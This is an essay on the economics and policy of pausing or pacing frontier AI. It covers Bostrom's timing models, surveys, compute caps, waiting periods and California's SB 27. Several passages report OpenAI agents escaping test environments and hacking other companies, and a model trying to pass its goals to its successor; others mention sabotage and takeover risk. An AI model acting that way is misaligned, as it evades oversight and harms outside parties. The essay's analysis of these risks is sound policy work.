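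If Huang was rounding, his estimate is consistent with a risk of this size, since a yearly chance of 0.1 percent adds up to about 0.4 percent by 2030, which rounds to zero. If he meant exactly zero, no evidence could change his estimate, because under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, a probability of zero always stays at zero. The Next Web points out that AI labs themselves publish risk estimates and safety thresholds rather than using such a figure.

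A rough comparison shows how small the risk would have to be for consumer benefits to outweigh it. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Suppose a year's pause cost American consumers $67 billion, the whole of last year's growth in surplus. The pause would be worth that price if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than

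$67 billion / $3.4 quadrillion = about 1 in 50,000.

The $67 billion leaves out business profits, medicine and science. If the true cost were ten times as high, the threshold would be 1 in 5,000. Regulators also derive their price for a life from small, everyday risks, and many people would consider the end of a whole country much worse than the sum of its deaths. The calculation can't show that a pause would lower the risk at all, and people who make the research argument deny that it would. But anyone who rejects a pause because of today's benefits needs good evidence that pausing would lower the risk by less than a few thousandths of a percentage point, and a few safe years can't provide that evidence.

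Accidents short of catastrophe are more informative. Airlines study near misses because crashes are too rare to provide enough evidence, and AI developers could do the same with incidents like OpenAI's. If agents escape their test environments more often, or do more damage each time, the danger is probably growing even though no one has died so far.

### What researchers and the public think

Many AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm but still take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 68 percent thought that if AI became better than people at every task, good outcomes would be more likely than bad ones. But almost half of these optimists saw at least a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human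 extinction.

The answers depended on how the question was worded. Researchers gave a median of 5 percent when asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Another group gave a median of 10 percent when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so its probability should not be higher. Researchers evidently do not have precise estimates, and the medians are better evidence that many of them are worried than of how large the risk is.

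The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part. They answered almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, so their views may have changed.

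The public is much less enthusiastic about AI than experts are. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fifty-six percent of the experts, but only 17 percent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Experts may know more about what AI can do, but many also earn their living from it.

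In 2026, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow reports that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76 percent compared with 54 percent). About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

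In the consumer-surplus survey of March 2026, 64 percent of AI users thought it not too likely or not at all likely that AI would automate their jobs, and 20 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. These results do not contradict the poll above, which asked different people different questions.

The AP-NORC question about pace did not cover a pause or whether AI's benefits exceed its harms. Someone who answers "too fast" may want a halt, a slower pace or only better regulation, and may still value existing AI. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the poll, regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests, but she is deeply worried about its effect on children and wants the government to regulate the companies that make it.

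## The cost of delaying benefits still to come

A pause would leave people with the AI they already have, so most of the loss would be the benefits that stronger systems could have brought. If such systems could cure diseases and slow ageing, faster development might save some people who would die during a pause. Nobody can measure these benefits yet, so this argument against a pause depends on forecasts.

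Dario Amodei makes one of the boldest claims about AI's future benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its central idea, according to Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, is that advanced AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. If medicine advanced at that speed, a person of 60 might live to receive treatments that would otherwise arrive in the 2120s.

A year's pause would not destroy that century of progress. It would postpone each treatment by a year, and the cost would be the lives that the treatments would have saved in that time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day worldwide, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of them, a year's delay costs about 31 million lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so a year's pause saves more lives than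 it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

31 million / 8 billion = about 0.4 percentage points.

That is roughly 200 times the risk reduction needed to make up for losing a year's growth in what American consumers get from AI. Future cures are therefore a much better reason than present benefits to oppose a pause, provided that AI would deliver those cures.

### The surgery analogy

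Bostrom's paper is the most detailed version of this argument, and it surprised people who knew him for warning about superintelligence. He compares AI development to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for nothing. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months, though the risk on any one day is small. The operation could kill the patient immediately or add many healthy years. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die in the meantime.

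He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (73) and rounding. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

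(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. When Bostrom instead assumes a gain of only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the acceptable risk falls to 33 percent. He considers 1,400 conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections. But no doctor has ever stopped a person's risk of death from rising with age, so a reader who doubts this is possible should give the 97 percent little weight.

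### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the option that supporters of a pause want, which is to launch later and more safely. Bostrom adds it by letting safety research lower the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research lowers the risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. People then maximise their life expectancy by waiting until the risk has fallen to

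(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*).

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, even a patient decision-maker in this model launches when the chance of killing everyone is still 19 percent. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

The next table applies the formula to different starting risks and speeds of research.

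| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful. When research is very slow, an early launch can be better because waiting achieves so little, and when research is very fast, a short wait is better because the launch soon becomes safe.

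The model probably overestimates the harm of a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, so 200 million of today's 8 billion people die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million who actually do. Most people alive now are young and will die decades from now. If the starting risk is 20 percent and research lowers it by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The best delay is somewhat shorter than that because today's population will age during the wait, but it is still much longer than 8 months.

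Bostrom also tests other ways of valuing a longer life. The following figures assume a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People value each later year 3 percent less | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
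| Extra years bring diminishing returns | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of distant centuries much more than the value of the next few decades. A better life after the launch shortens the wait because people then lose more by delaying. Diminishing returns make people more cautious. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

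### Moving quickly, then pausing

In the model described so far, safety research proceeds at a constant speed. Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once researchers had the finished system, because they could test it directly and use it as an assistant. In his fuller model, research makes moderate progress before AGI exists, very rapid progress for some weeks or months afterwards, and fast progress for about another year. It then slows as researchers run out of easy problems.

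Waiting is most valuable during that burst. Suppose, as an invented example, that research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year before AGI exists and by half in the first year afterwards. That first year then lowers the risk as much as about six and a half earlier years. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then delay full deployment by some months or a few years.

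Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model. Researchers start by treating risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent as equally likely for the system. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 percent, and one failure would raise it to about 80 percent. Such tests hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, since both kinds of system usually pass. Bostrom concludes that developers should decide when to launch based on test results rather than fix a date in advance. He adds that testing helps only if they are willing to stop after a bad result.

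This is the strongest form of the research argument, since it assumes that researchers learn most from the system they are worried about. It also assumes that the system does no harm while they study it. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. The takeoff model by Gan, the Texas A&M economist, also counts the danger of operating a system, and a late pause looks much worse in it. Bostrom does consider a case in which the ordinary death rate doubles once AGI exists, which shortens the best pause modestly. But OpenAI's agents did their hacking during a test, and a far more capable system might do the same during the months Bostrom sets aside for studying it.

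People would also have to stop just when the system had become most valuable. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, accepts that an immediate pause would be hard to negotiate and carry out, but thinks a pause at human-level AI would be harder still. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that a pause takes time to take effect, while development continues, and that one successful pause would make a second more likely. Bostrom worries that an early pause could instead look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it matters. Neither side has evidence from AI, because nobody has yet tried a pause.

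### Whose lives count

Bostrom's results depend heavily on counting only people alive today. Häggström finds this out of character for a philosopher whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a one-year delay takes away about a millionth of its future, and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. In the example above, where the best time to launch comes at a risk of 19 percent, a further year would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points, or 20,000 times as much. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper to show that very long delays can be best when future people count.

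In his defence, Bostrom says he examined one moral standpoint and left the other for later work. He has told critics he would not endorse the standpoint all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view. He also thinks it describes real governments better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live does. Häggström replies that this defence lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally, and that a researcher is responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first.

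Even people who care little about distant generations may want humanity to continue. Growiec and Prettner (2026) suggest in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of human extinction, since a person who dies can leave children behind. The surgery analogy leaves this out, because the patient's family survives a failed operation. Bostrom argues that the wish to protect one's grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels the wish to save one's parents, which favours speed. That may be true within families, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to still exist in 200 years.

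Häggström's most practical objection is about consent, since a patient chooses surgery for himself but a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. He thinks requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper, but he warns that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and that people can misjudge their own interests. Häggström calls it paternalism to override people's wishes on those grounds, and objects to it when pursuing longer lives could mean a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

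People would disagree about the launch date even if they thought only of themselves. With the same 50 percent starting risk, a person who expects to live eight more years does best if developers launch at once, while one who expects to live 60 more should want them to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from speed, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. Some people hold that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour the young and a longer wait. Bostrom responds by citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health during the rest.

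In his averages, Bostrom also assumes that everyone would share in the gains. Suppose that only one person in ten received the 1,400 years and the others still had 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, which would justify a risk of up to 77 percent by Bostrom's first calculation, but nine people in ten would run that risk without any gain in life expectancy. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries or companies would gain most, and his models include no outcome worse than death, such as permanent subjection to whoever controls the AI.

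There may also be safer ways to get some of the same benefit. Bostrom gives the example of a medical advance, expected within five years, that would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent without superintelligence. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten years. Specialised AI might help produce such an advance even during a pause.

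### Growth against extinction

Economists usually measure the benefits of AI by how much people can consume rather than by how long they live. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a government decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth adds less to people's well-being as they get richer. If AI also lowers ordinary death rates, the government should accept a much higher total risk.

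Growiec and Prettner make the role of wealth easier to see. They compare a safe economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI either causes extinction immediately or raises growth to, for example, 30 percent a year. The value of consuming *C* is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*<sup>1−*θ*</sup> − 1) / (1 − *θ*),

where *C* is a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive and *θ* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*, and value has no upper limit. Raising consumption from 100 to 10,000 times the minimum then doubles its value. When *θ* is 1.5, value can never exceed 2, and the same rise takes it only from 1.8 to 1.98. Growiec and Prettner prefer a *θ* above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find one.

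The highest acceptable chance of extinction varies greatly with this number. The middle column below gives their results for people who discount the future by 3 percent a year.

| *θ* | Acceptable risk in the paper | If people now consume 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

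The last column uses the same equations with a different starting level of consumption. The published results fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum, which looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a realistic multiple. Someone that rich has almost nothing to gain from growth, so hardly any risk is acceptable. If people now consume 50 times the minimum, the acceptable risk at a *θ* of 1.5 is about 30 times as high. That would still be below many researchers' estimates of the danger, but too high to summarize as "almost none".

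Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. This conclusion is more robust than any of the thresholds, because even a planner who would accept a large risk should spend heavily to reduce it. They also warn that a few company heads or politicians may make the decision, and that such people seem unusually willing to gamble.

Their results differ from Bostrom's largely because they count different losses. In their safe economy, humanity goes on forever, and the deaths of individuals do not count as an additional loss. In Bostrom's model, everyone now alive dies without superintelligence. He uses the same family of curves for diminishing returns, but applies it to years of life with a *θ* of only 0.26. That value comes from studies of how people value ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for a life of 1,400 years.

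### Learning about harms

These models treat the size of the danger as known, or let it fall on a schedule. Other economists ask how people find out about it. Suppose a stronger AI system would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years if it is safe and do 1,000 of damage if it is not, and that nobody can undo its release. The chance that it is unsafe is 5 percent. Releasing it now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

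If people could learn whether the system is safe by waiting a year, waiting is worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, because they lose a year of benefits but never release a dangerous system. If they would learn nothing in that year, waiting is worth only 35.5. So a release that looks worthwhile today can still be premature, depending on what people can learn without releasing the system.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, group Joshua Gans's 2025 work (Gans is a different economist from Gan) with models in which people learn about a technology by using it. If that were the only way to learn, waiting would bring no information, and the case for early but limited use would be stronger. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model, a company decides how far to scale a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can't reverse any step. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal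 more about the danger. The company may know more than the regulator, but it suffers less than its full share of any harm or gets more than its share of any gain.

They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company's exact motives and however it learns. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology given what it knows, forbids the company to go further, and revises the limit as evidence comes in, but does not penalise the company for going more slowly. Because the company is less cautious than society, its choice to stay below the limit does society no harm on average, and may reflect bad news that the regulator has not heard. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only one of the policies with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

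The result depends on irreversibility, since a regulator who could undo failures could let companies experiment freely. It also concerns a single company and leaves out rivals abroad. It does not determine how high the limit should be. A regulator who expects to learn little by waiting could set a high limit, while one who expects research to reveal or remove dangers might set a limit so low that it amounts to a pause for several years.

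### Whether a pause would ever end

All these calculations change if a temporary pause becomes permanent. Suppose that going on carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone and that a short pause would lower it to 10 percent. Let *s* be the chance that development never resumes, in which case people live out their ordinary 40 years. With Bostrom's lifespans, and ignoring deaths during the short pause, pausing is better if

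(1 − *s*) × 0.9 × 1,400 + *s* × 40 > 0.8 × 1,400,

which requires *s* to be below about 11 percent. People who care mainly about future generations could accept a higher chance, because humanity would survive a permanent ban and later generations could lift it.

Bostrom calls this outcome a "permaban" and describes two ways it could happen without anyone intending it. Governments might keep putting off the launch while always meaning to go ahead soon. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, and so prefer to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

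Opponents of a pause can also point to the bans on cloning people and on editing human embryos for reproduction, which have no obvious end. These bans show that governments can keep a technology off limits for a long time. They are imperfect precedents, though, because a country gains little economic or military power by cloning people but could gain a great deal from AI.

A collapse of investment could stop AI development even after governments lifted a ban. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to Moore's law (the long-run improvement of computer chips) and the rapid growth of spending. Spending depends on momentum, and wolajacy thinks it would be very hard to restart once investors lost confidence. The post therefore concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", in which funding dries up and only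 Moore's law remains.

Investors might well panic, since much of their investment depends on models that a pause would forbid. But companies could still sell their existing models, and an AI winter would not be permanent. Growiec and Prettner put the historical pace of Moore's law at 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, the same money buys ten times as much computing power after about ten years, so strong AI would become affordable again even if spending never recovered. The delay could still be very bad for people alive today. In Bostrom's model, more than half of them would die within 30 years.

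Supporters of a pause have often heard the fear that it would last for ever. Elmore, who left a job in animal welfare to campaign for one, writes in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that more than one person had told her AGI might never get built if she succeeded. Most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project similarly believes that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it for good, and proposes delaying it until 2040.

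The chance of a permanent ban depends heavily on who imposes the pause. If a leading company stops on its own, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, which is why Bostrom considers this kind relatively attractive. An international ban with strict inspections could last much longer, because development could not continue anywhere else. Critics can't easily argue both that other countries would cheat on such a ban and that it would last for ever, since widespread cheating would end it. Governments could make a permanent ban less likely by giving the pause an expiry date that they would have to vote to extend, but the pause might then expire before the safety research is finished.

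## Slowing development without stopping research

A government that fears both an AI catastrophe and a permanent ban could slow development without halting it. Labs would keep building stronger models, and safety researchers would have more time to study and use each one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers such pacing to a pause because he expects AI progress to resume from a worse position after a pause. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that its supporters and opponents can therefore say almost anything about it.

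### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

Calls to pace AI development became common in July 2026, when employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

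The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and rules that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. People who want a halt could therefore sign alongside people who hope never to need the tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive, while Ilya Sutskever, who now heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The signatures are strong evidence that people inside the labs are worried, but they provide little evidence of support for any particular rule.

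In September, after OpenAI's hacking incident and faster progress had changed his mind, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety promises and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
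3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The same month, the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and strongly agrees with two further conditions, that states should remain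 free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. The first two reasons also count against a slowdown, which gives up some of the lead and postpones some of the benefits. They favor a short delay over a long one, but they don't show that six months of slower work is better than three months of no work. They are also stronger reasons to think a pause undesirable than to think it infeasible.

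### Limits on computing power

A government can slow capability research most directly by limiting the chips available for it. In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that each lab use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Raising the customers' share to 100 percent would amount to a pause.

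*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) favors capping the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capability research and letting the lab divide up the rest. In the paper's example, a lab uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research, 19 percent for customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety. Under one possible cap, capability research would drop to 19 percent, while customers would get 51 percent and other research 11 percent, almost three times as much as before.

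How much a cap slows progress depends on who does the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for research. Suppose a cap cuts the lab's share for capability research from 64 to 15 percent, which leaves 23 percent of the original *C*. If people do all the work, *L* stays the same and progress falls to about 52 percent of its old rate. If AI agents running on the same chips do all the work, *L* shrinks as much as *C* does, and progress falls to 23 percent. A cap therefore slows research more as AI takes over the work.

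In another model, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The model leaves out the case that most worries supporters of pacing, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress no longer depends much on chips.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast AI self-improvement, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to agree on something more durable.

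If labs must devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, they could label capability work as safety work. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring labs to publish the results and most of the code from work done with that share. A lab that used it for capability research would then be using its own computing power to produce advances that its competitors could also use. But a lab that has to publish its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which makes the results less relevant to its real models. The project therefore suggests starting at about 5 percent, allowing exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raising the minimum once the arrangement works.

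Under the formula from Gan's takeoff model, raising safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent makes researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast. Labs could take the extra computing power from capability research or from customers, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options.

All these rules require somebody to know how a lab uses its chips. In a fuller version under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each lab log every job it runs, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The lab would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not capability research, and an outside auditor would check the report. They admit that the line between capability research and other research is hard to define, and that executives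 could lie.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule for pacing AI development needs verified reports of how labs allocate their computing power, even if the rule does not mention computing power. Without these reports, a lab could obey the rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on the others.

### Waiting periods

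A waiting period lets a lab finish and sell a new model, but for a set time the lab may not use it to help build the next one. Amodei proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment.

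Anthropic's rule covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so safety researchers lose almost nothing. They can test the new model, examine its internal workings and use it as an assistant from the first day, while capability researchers use an older one. In Carlsmith's terms, each new tool enters the safety loop before the capability loop. A waiting period also delays the point at which a model skilled enough to sabotage research has the opportunity to do so.

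The exemption for safety research could be hard to keep. Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as capability research, and many projects combine it with safety work. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. If that happened, safety researchers would also have to wait.

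Lifland gives the project's forecasts of how much time such periods would gain. In these forecasts, the longer period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
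| 14 days, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are medians of wide ranges, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. They also come from a group that favours a much greater slowdown. Lifland still welcomes waiting periods and thinks even the 14-day version is worthwhile as practice.

Lifland also examined a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of a model's training. The forecast is that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the lab's other research continues, and the run can use any better methods researchers find in the meantime.

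If such delays reduced risk as much as early pauses of the same length do in Gan's takeoff scenario, a two-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 69 percent, and a two-week delay to about 74 percent. The comparison is crude because a waiting period adds most of its time later, when models are more informative but also more dangerous to run.

Compute caps and waiting periods slow different stages of development. If a cap makes research three times as slow, an early stage of 12 months takes 36, but a late stage of one month takes only three. A waiting period adds a similar amount of time to each generation of models, so it slows development most when generations follow one another quickly. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) therefore favour using both if politics allows, and slightly prefer the cap if only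 one is possible.

### Safety evidence as a condition

Caps and waiting periods apply regardless of how safe a model is. Amodei also wants the government to hold back models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match. A lab could proceed if it had good evidence of this, and would otherwise have to do more safety research first. The rule need not stop researchers from studying a blocked model, unless it forbids training the model at all.

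The AI Futures Project described a more exact version in August. Several independent assessors would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe, and the government would cap the average estimate, for example at 1 percent a month. The project acknowledges that a 1 percent monthly risk is enormous by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

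Such a limit would reward precautions that a cap would not. If a lab caught its model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it would have to withdraw the model or fix the problem, which is more useful than continuing slowly. Labs would also have a reason to choose less efficient designs that are easier to monitor. But they would have less reason to fund alignment research that might produce results only after several years.

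Nobody can yet measure the risk well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI framework on this point. The framework specifies in detail how federal law would override state law but gives much less detail on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about safety studies that share a hidden assumption also applies here, because assessors who rely on the same mistaken theory would agree with one another and still be wrong.

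In August the AI Futures Project considered a risk limit the best system in principle. Lifland now thinks governments should start with limits on computing power, although he agrees that they should be able to block dangerous models. That order seems sensible because an auditor can count chips today, while a reliable estimate of catastrophic risk may require years of safety research.

### California's bill

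A California bill would turn these ideas into law. The state's attorney general and a state senator introduced it in December 2026 to slow AI's advance, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, would cap computing power for AI research and impose a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank.

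During the wait, a developer could still train the new model further, evaluate it, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that the bill might, quite optimistically, gain a year or so. Although they have advised one of its sponsors, they list serious weaknesses. The waiting period exempts models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and better methods may already make a new model that small better than a larger one several months old. A lab could use the small model for its research and hardly slow down. Independent checks of how labs use their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

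Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB* but says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried too much about officials applying it badly. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

### Critics who want a pause

Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American labs to resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. He thinks rules within one country can't be enough, because the slowdown he wants would last far longer than the American lead.

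Häggström objects mainly to the size of Anthropic's offer. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI past the point where Anthropic could stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Even that total assumes that nothing else advances during each wait. In Lifland's model, labs continue working with older AI models, so the delay is shorter. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days alone. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whether or not its rivals do.

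Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used to favour narrow technical rules. At a conference in November he said that companies had blocked those rules for years and that "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exemptions for specialised systems such as AlphaFold. Labs could still sell access to existing models. They would spend the time making those models more reliable, fixing hidden weaknesses and helping to repair critical infrastructure. The pause would therefore allow much safety research to continue, except research that needs a stronger model.

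### Critics who doubt the need or the method

Market demand rewards AI models that satisfy the people who pay for them, which is only part of alignment. Customers have reason to prefer a programming agent that follows instructions, but they may even prefer a model that flatters them. They also can't see how a lab uses a model internally, and they don't bear all the harm when it escapes from a test and attacks another company. Mark Zuckerberg sees little need for rules because he thinks demand already rewards alignment. Zhao, the chief scientist of Zuckerberg's AI division, indicated by signing the employees' statement that governments may need more than market pressure.

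Others fear that rules would let China take the lead. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that will matter more as AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Project adds that American labs are not yet secure against hackers working for a foreign state. If the labs race ahead, China might steal the results, while a slower pace would give the labs time to improve their security. The project nevertheless estimates that domestic rules could provide at most a year or so of extra time. An international agreement could provide several years and potentially decades.

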